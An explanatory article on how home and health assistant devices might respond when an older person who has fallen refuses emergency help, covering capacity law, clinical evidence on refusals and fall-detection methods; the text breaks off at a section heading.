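# When a person who may need emergency help refuses it: how home and health assistant AIs should respond

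## The situation: a fall, a refusal and two ways to be wrong

Many older people now live with a device that can summon help, such as a watch that detects hard falls, a wall sensor, a smart speaker or, occasionally, a robot. Falls are the main reason people buy one. About a third of people over 65 fall each year, and half of those over 80, according to *Knowledge, skills and attitudes of older people and staff about getting up* (2020), a British interview study. Deciding what the device should do when someone refuses its help is a separate problem from detecting the fall.

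Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone and takes a blood thinner, a drug that slows clotting. At two in the morning she falls in her kitchen and tells her home assistant, "I'm fine, don't call anyone." She may have slid down a cupboard door, bruised a hip and want only to go to bed. Or she may have hit her head and be less clear about what happened than she sounds. The assistant has only her one sentence and perhaps a sensor reading to judge by. If it does nothing, that is also a response, and the assistant's designers have chosen it whether or not they thought about this case.

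Four terms help describe the choice. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. An adult who has capacity may refuse help, even unwisely. Clinicians judge capacity by four abilities, including understanding the facts and expressing a choice. Overriding a refusal means calling for help or passing on information even though the user has said no. Escalation means bringing in other parties, such as a relative or an ambulance service, in a set order. A check-in is a question, such as "Are you okay?", that a system asks the user after a possible emergency.

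### What the devices can perceive and do

A wearable measures little besides its wearer's movement. Apple says its watch responds to a hard fall with a tap on the wrist, a sound and an alert, which the wearer can dismiss by tapping "I'm OK". While the wearer keeps moving, the watch waits for a response and does not call anyone. After about a minute without movement, it starts a 30-second countdown, then calls the emergency services and notifies the wearer's emergency contacts. The watch would therefore not automatically call for help if a woman were shuffling around on the kitchen floor, unable to stand.

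Room sensors can detect a fall without the person wearing a device. Suffolk County Council explains in a guide to a wall-mounted radar that the sensor detects when a person is present and when they go from standing or sitting to the floor. The radar may register a pet as a second person who has come to help, and send no alert. Some room devices also speak. The Care Home Environment's *Innovative light set to transform falls prevention and detection* describes a lamp that detects a fall, asks the resident if they are okay, and messages carers or family if the resident doesn't answer or calls for help.

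With a voice assistant, the user usually has to start the exchange. Amazon's *Call Urgent Response with Alexa Emergency Assist* describes a service that connects a user who says "call for help" to an agent, who can request police, fire or ambulance. The service does not replace 911, and it notifies the user's emergency contacts of the call. A health chatbot typically has even less information, since it works from what the person types or says, and often it can only advise her to call someone.

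Robots can combine several of these channels. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot programmed to look for a sudden drop of the body, prolonged lying and closed eyes, and to listen for phrases such as "I cannot get up". When it finds enough evidence, the robot asks "Are you okay?" and waits between 20 and 60 seconds, less if the signs accumulate, before raising the alarm. If the person says "okay", the episode ends, and if they are still on the floor, the software ignores the fact that they are lying down until they get up. But the speech software recognises only four commands ("help", "okay", "stop" and "reset"). The woman's reply, "I'm fine, don't call anyone", contains none of them, so on the published rules the countdown would run out and the alarm would sound. The team tested these rules in 105 automated trials and 25 physical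 ones staged by a single researcher, which show that the timing works but not how frightened or confused people answer.

Both the watch and the robot treat the right word or tap as a final refusal, whatever state the person is in.

### The two errors

The assistant can err by calling an ambulance against the woman's wishes when she understands her position and would rather manage alone. It can also err by accepting a refusal that she was unfit to make because a blow to the head, an infection or drink had left her unable to grasp the risk. Whether the assistant chose wrongly depends on her capacity at the time, not on how the night turns out. Listening to a clear-headed refusal does not wrong her, even if she later learns that she has cracked a rib, and calling for help when she is confused is defensible even if the crew finds only a bruise.

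Overriding her refusal can do her more harm than a lost night's sleep. In *There is more to life than risk avoidance* (2018), older people described falls as shameful, for example when one led to an unnecessary hospital visit, and spoke of hiding pain to reassure staff and relatives. Information about a fall can also do lasting damage. For *Health Emergencies, Falls, and Use of Communication Technologies by Older People* (2022), Melchiorre, D'Amen and colleagues interviewed 120 frail Italians who lived alone or with a paid carer. After one of them broke a femur in a fall, a son declared that his parent could no longer live alone. A user who expects her assistant to bring about the same result can also unplug it, and then it can't help at her next fall, when she might want it to.

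Wrongly accepting her refusal exposes her to two dangers, a long time on the floor and an untreated injury. Researchers call the first a long lie, which usually means being on the floor, unable to get up, for an hour or more after a fall. *Concept of the term long lie* (Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach, 2023) reviewed 22 studies and found some definitions with thresholds as short as five minutes and others with none. The harms it lists include hypothermia, dehydration, pressure injuries, infection, sepsis and a lasting fear of falling. Compressed muscle can also break down and release its contents into the blood, a condition called rhabdomyolysis that may block the kidneys. *Rhabdomyolysis in older adults* (2024) gives long immobility, usually after a fall, as the most common cause in that age group.

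How long a person lies on the floor after a fall matters a great deal. In one of the hospital studies that Kubitza and colleagues reviewed, patients had lain there for an average of 1.9 days and stayed in hospital for 27 days. In a second study, the figures were 18.8 hours and 14 days, and in a third, about two hours and two days. Because the studies covered different patients in different hospitals, they don't show how much each extra hour on the floor lengthens a hospital stay, but they do suggest that help late in the night is worth much more than help at noon the next day.

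The other danger, for a woman on a blood thinner, is bleeding inside the skull. *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults* (Dubucs, Even and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,620 patients aged 65 or over who had hit their heads in a fall from standing, a chair or bed and had a brain scan at one of five European emergency departments. Seventy-two of them (4.4%) had a significant bleed, five needed neurosurgery and ten died of the brain injury. Blood thinners were not linked to a higher risk. Of the patients with a bleed, 40% took anticoagulants, compared with 45% of those without one. Confusion, vomiting, headache, loss of consciousness and a blow to the scalp were better predictors. The study left out people who never reached hospital or whom doctors chose not to scan, so 4.4% probably overstates the risk from an ordinary fall in the kitchen.

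In the same study, 15 of the 872 patients with no symptoms after the fall had a significant bleed (1.7%), compared with 24 of the 209 who were acutely confused (11%). A person can therefore sincerely say "I'm fine" and be wrong, though not often. Confusion is the usual reason to doubt a person's capacity to refuse help, and so to give the refusal less weight. It also makes serious injury several times more likely.

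### What exactly is she refusing?

"Don't call anyone" can mean at least three things: no ambulance, no call to her family, or no more questions. People may want one of these without the others. Eleven of Melchiorre and colleagues' interviewees had rung a doctor or the emergency services themselves in an emergency, some because they did not want to trouble their children. Others would welcome a neighbour but dread a hospital. Her words don't literally forbid the assistant to ask again in ten minutes, although she may well mean that too.

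Existing products link calling for help with notifying emergency contacts. Apple's watch messages the user's emergency contacts after it calls the emergency services, and Amazon's service notifies them of a call to its agents. A woman who would accept a paramedic but cannot face her son hearing about it may refuse both, and an assistant that treats this as a refusal of all help has misunderstood her objection.

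### How often people go without help

The best-known figures on this come from *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008), which followed 110 people aged over 90 in Cambridge, England, for a year. The 90 women and 20 men were surviving participants in a larger population study. Just over half lived in ordinary homes, and the rest in sheltered housing or institutions. The researchers collected reports through fall calendars, telephone calls and visits, and questioned carers as well as the people who fell.

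Sixty-six of the 110 people fell at least once, for a total of 265 falls, and the person was alone in 82% of them. Of those 66 people, 53 (80%) could not get up without help after at least one fall, and 20 (30%) lay on the floor for an hour or more. Twelve of these 20 had a fall-related hospital admission during the year. Long lies were associated with serious injuries and later moves into care. Lying on the floor for a long time can cause harm, but an injury such as a broken hip can also be what keeps a person there.

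Fleming and Brayne counted 143 falls in which the person was alone and could not get up. The person had a pendant or call bell in 141 of these falls but did not use it in 113 (80%). Thirty-eight of the 141 falls became long lies, and in 37 of those the person did not use the alarm. Of the 28 falls in which the person did use the alarm, only one or perhaps two became long lies.

Not all of those 113 silent alarms were refusals. More than half were in institutions, where the alarm was often a bell fixed to a wall or bed. One woman had taken off her pendant before going to bed, could not reach it after she fell, and lay there until morning. Another, whom a carer found confused on the floor, wrongly believed she had set off her alarm. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted a long lie, with odds about eight times as high after adjustment for age, sex and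 mobility (confidence interval 2 to 31). The size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction fits the simplest explanation, that the most impaired people are the least able to call. A system that treats silence as consent to be left alone is therefore most likely to fail people with severe cognitive impairment.

The woman in the kitchen is a decade younger than this group, and her odds are better. Fleming and Brayne cite an earlier British survey in which 16% of people over 65 who fell at home lay on the floor for more than an hour.

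For *Fall incidents unraveled* (2013), Vlaeyen, Deschodt and colleagues put cameras in the rooms of three frail women in Belgian care facilities and recorded 26 of their 30 falls. None of the women could get up unaided after any of these falls. When nobody else was in the room, they spent an average of 28 minutes on the floor if they did not use an alarm and 11 minutes if they did. These averages come from only five falls without an alarm and 14 with one, and a difference of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.445). They also mostly reflect two women's falls, because the third woman fell only once. One of the two accounted for 15 of the recorded falls.

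The time it took to use an alarm in the same recordings may be a more useful detail for designers. The two women who used one took 70 seconds on average, and one call took almost four minutes. The woman with cognitive impairment averaged 133 seconds and tended to lie still after a fall. The other averaged 34 seconds and tended to move about and call out. A countdown of a minute or less would have expired before many of the calls from the woman with cognitive impairment.

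### Why people say no

A wish not to be a burden is a common reason for refusing help. One of Melchiorre and colleagues' interviewees spent a whole night on the floor rather than disturb a daughter who had work the next day, and rang her in the morning. *Help-Seeking Behaviors Among Older Adults* (Teo, Churchill and colleagues, 2022), a review of 52 studies, found the same motive, along with fear that accepting help would threaten independence and mistrust of doctors who had brushed off earlier complaints. Many people also underestimated their symptoms or put them down to age. Refusals of this last kind rest on a factual mistake that a good question might correct.

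Fear of what happens after the ambulance comes is harder to argue with. A participant in Fleming and Brayne's study was wearing her alarm but didn't use it "for fear of being taken into hospital", and then spent a quarter of an hour shuffling to an armchair. Another wanted to get up without help and resented needing any. The fear of losing one's home is realistic, given how relatives sometimes react to a fall.

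Cost can keep people from buying an alarm and from accepting help in an emergency. De San Miguel, Lewin and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring risk profiles and emergency frequency of purchasers and non-purchasers*, followed older Australians who had enquired about an alarm. Among non-buyers who answered the question, 77% rated cost as a very important reason for not buying one, and 30% said the same of having nobody to name as a contact. Within the year, around four in ten of both buyers and non-buyers had an emergency in which an alarm could have helped. Teo and colleagues found that cost also deters older people from using health services, and someone who expects a bill for the ambulance has an obvious motive to say she is fine.

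Privacy and pride matter too. Meng and colleagues cite research in which older people objected to fixed cameras as continuous surveillance. *Deciding about the use of a Personal Safety Alerting Device* (Thilo, Schols and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups with 32 Swiss people aged 75 to 90, only one of whom used such a device. Some saw the device as a stigma of ageing. Others had considered the danger and accepted it, remarking that nobody can insure against everything in life. A person who has reached that view during the day may still hold it at two in the morning.

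The person who refuses is also often right. Arnadottir, Hafsteinsdottir and colleagues, in *Falls documented after personal emergency alarm call-outs in Iceland*, counted 457 falls among alarm users over 12 months. According to the responders' reports, the falls happened most often at night, and only 6.6% led to ambulance transport. *Knowledge, skills and attitudes of older people and staff about getting up* cites a range of 11% to 56% for fall-related emergency calls that end without a journey to hospital. But an unhurt person may still need help getting up. The same paper cites an estimate that about half of those who fall without injury can get themselves off the floor. Of the 26 falls that Vlaeyen and colleagues filmed, 17 caused no injury, and in all 17 the woman could not stand up by herself.

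## How doctors and ambulance crews judge a refusal

Ambulance crews hear refusals like the one in the kitchen every day. Doctors and lawyers have worked out a procedure for judging whether a person has the capacity to refuse. It sets out what a valid refusal requires, and research on it shows how often trained people misjudge refusals. A home assistant can't follow the whole procedure, because much of it involves examining the person.

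### Four abilities

Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who turns down an amputation because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body whole. Her doctor of 15 years has noticed growing confusion over the past year, and she now seems depressed. Her reason for refusing doesn't disqualify her, and neither does the confusion. What matters under American law, with some variation between states, is whether she has four abilities. Adapted to a fall at home, Appelbaum's questions for testing them might run like this:

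| Ability | What the person has to do | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the basic facts about the problem, the help on offer and the risks of accepting or declining it | "Can you tell me in your own words why I'm worried about your head?" |
| Appreciation | Accept that those facts apply to her | "What do you think could happen to you tonight if nobody comes?" |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and give reasons for her choice | "What makes staying here better for you than having someone look at you?" |
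| Expressing a choice | State a decision clearly and keep to it | "So what would you like to do?" |

A patient can understand a risk without appreciating that it applies to her. For example, a woman who has fallen in her kitchen might correctly explain that a blow to the head is more dangerous for people on blood thinners, yet insist from the floor that she has not fallen. American courts have held that patients who do not acknowledge their illness cannot make valid decisions about treating it, and Appelbaum says they usually fail to acknowledge it because of delusion or pathological denial. Ordinary optimism about a bruised hip is not a failure of appreciation. The reasoning test concerns how a patient reached her decision, since patients are allowed to make choices that others find unreasonable.

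No diagnosis by itself shows whether a conscious person has the capacity to refuse help. According to Appelbaum, more than half of people with mild to moderate dementia may have impaired capacity, as may roughly half of those in hospital with acute schizophrenia and 20% to 25% of those admitted with depression. Many people in each group can therefore still decide for themselves.

Before judging whether a patient can decide for herself, the examiner must also make sure she has the relevant information, because she can't be faulted for leaving out a risk she was never told about. Fever, low oxygen or sedation may be clouding her thinking, and treating the cause may restore her capacity. If she is too frightened to take in the information, a trusted friend may help. When time allows, Appelbaum advises assessing her twice, at different times, before concluding that she can't decide.

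In *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues (2025) use "competency" for a court's finding and "capacity" for a clinician's judgment about one decision. Appelbaum treats the words as synonyms because neither lawyers nor doctors distinguish them consistently, and adds that taking every doubtful case to a judge would bring medicine and the courts to a halt. A device's estimate of a person's capacity is neither a court's finding nor a clinician's judgment, even if it comes from a language model that has questioned the person well.

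### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that every adult has capacity, so anyone who wants to override a refusal must show that the person lacks it. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise, or before taking all practicable steps to help them decide. Anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests, and must first consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

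The test itself also has four parts. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Failing one part is enough, provided the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. "Use or weigh" covers much of what American doctors call appreciation and reasoning. Retention is not a separate part of the American test, but the person only has to retain the information for a short time. A woman with dementia may have made a valid decision at two in the morning even if she has forgotten the conversation by breakfast.

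Under the test, the relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding, and someone has to explain these in a form that suits the person. A smart speaker that asks one question in a normal voice hasn't done this for a woman who isn't wearing her hearing aids. The person may also communicate the decision by any means, so a woman who can't speak after a stroke but can nod still has the right to refuse, even though a device that only listens would miss her answer.

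If a dispute reaches court, the Act allows the judge to find incapacity only if it is more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities").

### When help needs no consent

If the woman is unconscious, doctors and ambulance crews can treat her without waiting for her permission. The usual justification, according to Appelbaum, is that doctors may presume a reasonable person would have agreed to the treatment. McNeilly and colleagues trace the American rule to a 1914 New York judgment by Benjamin Cardozo. He affirmed every sane adult's right to decide what happens to their own body, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and treatment can't wait for consent. Courts and clinicians now extend the exception to people who are awake but lack capacity.

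The exception no longer applies once the person can decide again. Ambulance crews see this happen within minutes of giving sugar for dangerously low blood glucose or naloxone to reverse an opioid overdose. According to McNeilly and colleagues, a patient who wakes up and has capacity may refuse further treatment and the trip to hospital, even if the recovery might not last. If the patient loses capacity again while the crew is there, consent is again implied and the crew resumes treatment.

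That last step is debatable. A man who refused hospital knowing the naloxone might wear off has arguably already decided what should happen when it does. The presumption about a reasonable person is meant to cover what we don't know about the patient's wishes, which in his case may be little.

### What a crew does with a high-risk refusal

In a review, McNeilly and colleagues estimate that patients decline treatment or transport after 5% to 10% of emergency calls. Most of these refusals carry little danger. They reserve the term "high-risk refusal" for refusals by patients who may have a life-threatening condition. Many ambulance services have no protocol for high-risk refusals. In one study they cite, 32% of refusals had no record of the patient's capacity or of conditions that might have impaired it, such as alcohol, abnormal vital signs or reduced consciousness.

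The review proposes a checklist as a remedy. The crew records who the patient is, whether anyone has legal authority to decide for them, and whether they need an interpreter. The crew also asks about injury, drugs, alcohol and medicines, including blood thinners. They take two full sets of vital signs, measure blood glucose, record the heart's rhythm and examine the nervous system. Then they write down what they suspect and what could happen without treatment, explain both to the patient, and ask questions covering the four abilities. If the patient has capacity and still refuses, the crew tells them they can change their mind and call 911 at any time.

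A home assistant could hold the conversation and perhaps take some of the history, but it could not do most of the examination, which is how a crew would find low blood sugar or failing circulation causing an odd answer.

The checklist also includes calling a physician by phone or radio. McNeilly and colleagues strongly recommend this, based on some evidence that high-risk patients are more likely to go to hospital when a physician is involved. A higher transport rate could mean that physicians explain the danger better, or only that they press patients harder, and it doesn't show that more of the decisions were right. But paramedics in the Australian ambulance service that Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2017) studied for *'Popping nana back into bed'* dealt with refusals at the scene without consulting a doctor.

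If the crew is still unsure after the call, McNeilly and colleagues advise them to do what they believe is best for the patient and to record why they doubted the patient's capacity. They write that American courts tend to side with professionals who act in good faith. The English statute resolves doubt the other way, presuming that a person has capacity until someone establishes that they don't. An assistant that has to act on an ambiguous answer would behave differently under the two approaches, so its designers would have to choose one.

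Several groups of patients need rules of their own.

Drunk or drugged patients may still have capacity. Crews have to judge this from behaviour because a blood test can't settle it. A heavy drinker may think clearly at an alcohol level that would incapacitate someone else, and may become delirious when the level falls. McNeilly and colleagues recommend that crews restrain and hold intoxicated patients whose capacity is merely "in question", which seems to go further than their own principles allow.

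Dementia should prompt a careful assessment but not decide its result. The review urges particular caution with "lift assist" calls, in which a crew helps someone off the floor and leaves. If a person with cognitive decline can't give a proper account of the fall, the crew should recommend hospital. If the person refuses and lacks capacity, the crew looks for written instructions, then tries to reach a legally appointed decision-maker or the next of kin. The crew takes the person to hospital against their will only if all of that fails.

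A suicidal patient who seems to have capacity may still fall under an emergency exception because they are a danger to themselves. McNeilly and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that suicidal people tend to do worse on several of the abilities capacity requires, but an average can't show that a particular patient lacks them. Crews may also set aside an advance directive when the patient is unresponsive after a suicide attempt, since people usually write such documents with illness or accident in mind. In the interview study *Paramedics' perceptions of the care they provide to people who self-harm*, one British paramedic said they would rather get into trouble for taking an overdose patient to hospital against their will than leave them to die, although the Mental Capacity Act lets patients with capacity refuse.

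Patients near the end of life may have a do-not-resuscitate order or a POLST form, in which a clinician has written the patient's treatment wishes as medical orders. A patient with capacity can overrule the form at any time. If the patient lacks capacity, a valid form takes precedence over what relatives tell the crew. Children generally can neither consent to treatment nor refuse it.

### Should a riskier refusal face a harder test?

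The woman with the gangrenous foot will probably die without the amputation. Appelbaum concludes that she may refuse it, but should have to perform relatively well on the four abilities because her life is at stake. On this sliding scale, the test of capacity becomes more demanding as the likely result of the choice gets worse. An American presidential commission on medical ethics endorsed the idea, and many experts think it describes what courts do. Appelbaum balances this with a strong presumption in the patient's favour, under which only people at the very bottom of the range of ability should count as incapable.

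The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the best-known defence of the scale in their book *Deciding for Others*. They argue that a test of capacity balances respecting people's choices with protecting them from harm. A low standard is enough when a choice threatens little harm, but the standard should rise as the expected harm increases compared with the alternatives. On this view, the same person can be capable of accepting an ambulance but not of refusing one on the same night.

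Mark Wicclair, and separately Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, thought this consequence showed that the scale was flawed. Accepting an ambulance and refusing one draw on the same facts, so if the woman understands enough to accept, she also understands enough to refuse. Danger doesn't by itself make a decision harder to think through, just as a plank is no harder to balance on when it crosses a ravine instead of a ditch. The critics also suspected that the scale hides paternalism, because a doctor who dislikes a refusal can raise the standard until the patient fails, and then report that the patient lacked capacity. Culver and Gert preferred to admit that a competent patient can make a seriously irrational choice, and to argue openly about whether anyone may override it.

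Brock accepted that consenting to treatment and refusing it need not require the same standard of capacity. He replied that the purpose of assessing capacity is to decide whether a particular choice should stand, and that the two choices have different consequences.

A more modest version of the scale avoids most of the objection. It keeps the required ability fixed and varies how sure we need to be that the person has it. Crossing a plank over a ravine takes no more balance than crossing one on the ground, but we would check a stranger's balance more carefully before letting them try it. If the woman is muddled, accepting an ambulance by mistake means a bad night, while refusing one by mistake could kill her. So it makes sense to accept her "yes" at once and to follow up her "no" with another question. Crews treat high-risk refusals in a similar way, by asking more, examining more and bringing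 in a physician.

Even under this version, a woman who is fully able to decide may fail to prove it to a machine at two in the morning. The version also fits poorly with English law, which judges capacity on the balance of probabilities whatever is at stake. Under the Mental Capacity Act, though, she has more to understand when the stakes are higher, because she must understand the foreseeable consequences of her decision.

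### The objection from disability rights

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. Legal capacity here means the standing to make decisions that the law will respect. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states may not remove legal capacity because someone fails a test of mental capacity. It argued that such tests are applied mainly to disabled people and assume that an assessor can accurately judge what is happening in another person's mind. The committee wants people to be supported in making their own decisions instead of having others decide for them. If nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of the person's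 will and preferences, which may differ from what a doctor thinks is good for them.

One answer is that abolishing the test would leave the power to override a refusal but remove the criterion that limits it. *Mental health acts and out-of-hospital care* analysed the Australian laws under which paramedics take people for involuntary psychiatric assessment, and found that six of the eight Acts define capacity by mental function. Defining it this way conflicts with the convention but gives people some protection against unnecessary detention. New South Wales and the Northern Territory have no working definition, so paramedics there have to make a judgment that they may feel unequipped for and find hard to defend afterwards.

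Emergencies also limit what support can do. A delirious woman on the floor may need hours of treatment before explanation can help her, and someone has to decide in the meantime whether to call for help. The four abilities can at least be applied to a drunk 30-year-old as well as to a woman with dementia. But the committee's point about will and preferences still holds. Even when the woman on the floor can't decide, what she would have wanted is a better guide than what is medically best, and an assistant that has been in her home for years could have asked her about this beforehand.

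### How often clinicians get it wrong

Some evidence supports the committee's doubts about assessors. Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, pooled 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. About 2.8% of healthy older people lacked capacity, compared with 26% of patients on medical wards. Clinicians recognised only 42% of those who lacked it. A diagnosis of incapacity multiplied the odds that the patient lacked capacity by 7.9.

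Of 100 patients on a medical ward, 26 would lack capacity. At the pooled rates, doctors would spot 11 of them, miss 15, and wrongly judge that about four of the other 74 lacked it. Among 100 healthy older people, about three would lack capacity. The same doctors would spot one of them and wrongly judge that five others lacked it, so most of their findings of incapacity would be mistaken. A woman who has just fallen at home is more likely to lack capacity than the healthy older people and less likely than the ward patients, but nobody has measured how likely.

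In another study, cited by Appelbaum, as many as 48% of 302 acutely ill inpatients could not consent to treatment, and the teams caring for them had identified about a quarter of these patients. It is unclear why doctors miss so many. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, which traces the 42% figure to eight studies, suggests that they may fail to recognise incapacity or be reluctant to diagnose it.

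Doctors also disagree with one another, especially about patients whose capacity is in doubt. For *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), Marson and colleagues showed five experienced physicians videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Agreement on capacity was 98% for the healthy group and 56% for the patients. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for the patients, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

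Marson's group tried again in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (2000), this time having five physicians apply specific legal standards to each interview before giving their own verdict. Agreement on 21 people with Alzheimer's disease rose to 76%, with a kappa of 0.48. The explicit standards may well have helped, but the two studies aren't directly comparable, because 11 of the 21 had moderate disease and the earlier study had included only mild cases. The physicians agreed most, at 84%, on whether a patient had expressed a choice, and least, at 67%, on whether the patient appreciated its consequences. Someone who says "I'm fine, don't call anyone" has clearly expressed a choice, so the doubt is about whether they appreciate the consequences.

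Structured interviews help in judging capacity. Sessums and colleagues rated the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a short set of questions about the patient's actual decision, as the best tool available. When a patient is rated capable on it, the odds of incapacity fall to about a fifth of what they were before the test. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a general test of memory and orientation, was informative only at very high or very low scores. Scores of 20 to 24 out of 30 did not change the odds of incapacity.

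People under time pressure tend to judge capacity by whether a patient is alert and oriented. In *Prehospital care providers' understanding of responsibilities during a behavioural emergency*, South African ambulance crews described checking that a patient was fully conscious and knew the place and time, and some felt that assessing a mental state was beyond their training. Intensive care staff seem to make a similar mistake. Relias Media's *Decision-Making Capacity in the ICU* discusses research in which clinicians of every kind overestimated their patients' capacity, possibly because they mistook being awake for being able to decide. It also quotes a philosopher who spent weeks in intensive care. She sat up with the *London Review of Books* and answered questions sensibly, but by her own account she was "a psychological mess" and unfit to take part in decisions. A fluent answer to a smart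 speaker is weaker evidence of capacity than her behaviour was.

Fear of blame and the culture of the job also affect what crews do. Simpson and colleagues interviewed 33 Australian paramedics. Many did not regard falls as real ambulance work, and the paramedics' decisions about transport depended heavily on whether they expected their employer to back them. Barrett and Eaton-Williams (*A national perspective of ambulance clinicians' perceptions, experiences and decision-making processes*, 2024) surveyed 385 British ambulance staff about older people with head injuries. The staff were very confident about taking these patients to hospital but much less so about leaving them at home, and many doubted their own neurological examinations. Sterner, Holmberg and colleagues (*Decision-Making for Older Patients in Acute Prehospital Situations*, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found that professionals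 often end up making the decision themselves, and that fear of reprisals is one obstacle to sharing it. Records of what crews did are therefore a poor guide to which patients had the capacity to refuse.

### What happens to people who stay at home

Across all ages, few people come to serious harm in the first days after an ambulance leaves without them. *Patient safety in non-conveyance within prehospital emergency medical services* followed everyone left at the scene in one Danish region over two years. Within 48 hours, 4.9% were in hospital and 0.08% had died. The researchers caution that patients who refuse to go may be at greater risk than those a crew decides to leave. In the Netherlands, *An analysis of characteristics and associated factors for re-contacts after EMS non-conveyance* covered 19,563 cases, 5.0% of which led to another ambulance contact within 72 hours. The odds of another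 contact were about twice as high for people over 65.

Older people who fall do worse. According to the review *Exploring the Effectiveness of Emergency Medical Services Becoming Active in Fall Prevention*, 21% of lift-assist calls lead to an emergency department visit within two weeks, 12% to a hospital admission and 1% to a death. An earlier review, *A patient-safety and professional perspective on non-conveyance in ambulance care*, cites evidence that older people left at home after a fall are more likely to die than others of their age. Since most people in that comparison group had not just had a fall serious enough to need an ambulance, the evidence shows that a fall is a warning sign, but not whether going to hospital would have changed the outcome.

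The closest evidence on actual refusals is a New Jersey study, *Refusal of Emergency Medical Transport After a Fall* (Barr, Selman and colleagues, 2025), which traced 116 adults, with an average age of about 66, who had declined to go to hospital. Within 30 days, 38 of them (33%) had visited an emergency department. Within six months, 46 (40%) had been admitted to hospital, and within a year, 13 (11%) had died. Of the 47 who called an ambulance again within 30 days, 31 visited an emergency department in that time, compared with seven of the 69 who did not call again. This difference is partly circular, since a second call is one way people get to an emergency department. The study had no comparison group of people who accepted transport, and crews had recorded an altered mental state in only three cases, so it can't show whether refusals by people who lacked the capacity to decide turn out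 worse than refusals by people who had it.

Help that doesn't involve a hospital may reduce the risk, though the evidence is limited. *Ambulance responses to older adults who have fallen* (Gunson, Barley and colleagues, 2025) found only nine usable studies. In one British trial with 42 paramedics and 779 patients, a computerised decision tool roughly doubled the odds of a referral to a falls service and added nine minutes at the scene. Patients in the tool group came to no more harm than the others, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

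Head injuries are the main reason for caution. In *The non-conveyance of trauma patients in Swedish emergency medical services*, seven of the patients left at the scene (0.8%) died within 30 days. All seven had fallen, and crews had recorded a head injury in five. Eichinger, Robb and colleagues (2021) describe how this can happen to someone who seemed well in *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients*. An older brain has often shrunk, which leaves room inside the skull for blood to collect before the pressure rises. The person talks normally and then deteriorates fast. This is more common among people on blood thinners, although delayed bleeding is rare in all groups. So a lucid refusal at two o'clock is only moderate evidence about the woman's condition at four. A crew would have left by then, but her assistant is still there and can ask again.

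## Finding out whether there is an emergency: fall detection and false alarms

Before weighing a refusal, an assistant has to know whether anything happened. Often its only evidence is a sensor alarm, and with many detectors most alarms are false. If a woman who never fell says "I'm fine, don't call anyone," she is telling the truth. How cautiously the assistant should treat a refusal therefore depends partly on how accurate its detector is.

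### From a signal to an alarm

A watch or pendant contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes. Software combines the three readings into one figure, √(x² + y² + z²), expressed in g, the acceleration due to gravity. A person standing still produces about 1 g. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) reports that in a typical fall this figure dips as the body drops and spikes on impact. One of the algorithms tested in the paper sounds an alarm only if it detects a dip below 0.65 g, a peak above 2.8 g within a fraction of a second, a downward speed of at least 0.7 metres a second, and then a trunk tilted by more than 60 degrees. A woman who slides slowly down a cupboard door, or lands on her knees, may not set it off.

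Newer detectors learn the pattern of a fall from examples. For *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020), Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues gave a classifier five measurements: the depth of the dip in acceleration, the height of the peak, how closely the signal resembled an average fall, any rhythmic movement afterwards (which suggests walking), and how much the person moved over the next 24.5 seconds. The classifier turns these into a score between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds if the score is above a threshold.

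Radar sends out radio waves of steadily rising frequency and calculates the distance to an object from the difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and its echo. Using several antennas also gives the direction. A person lying still is harder to detect than one who is falling, because the echo hardly changes and the floor and furniture also return echoes. In *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026), Trinh, Thai and colleagues compare the echo from each spot with the average of its surroundings and count a detection if it is stronger by a set factor. They propose raising an alarm only after detections in a large share of frames over, say, 20 seconds. When seven volunteers lay on the floor of a furnished room, the method detected them in 92% of frames on average, but in only 40% for one volunteer in one position.

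*TAFALL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a $10 thermal sensor, which measures the heat coming from each part of a room. Its images, at 80 by 62 pixels, are too coarse to show a face. The software estimates where the person's joints are, calculates the body's centre of mass, and tracks whether it stays above the feet. The system detected 98% of test falls, all staged by people aged 20 to 39. It also ran for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room in care facilities. Causes of false alarms there included someone picking up an object, a backpack that hid the heat of its wearer's torso, and a warm patch of bed that the software mistook for a body.

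Cameras can follow posture directly, but posture alone can mislead. The robot that Meng and colleagues built starts a check whenever someone lies down or closes their eyes. Someone dozing on the sofa would have a minute to say "okay" before it raised the alarm, though it would check only once per nap.

### What a threshold trades

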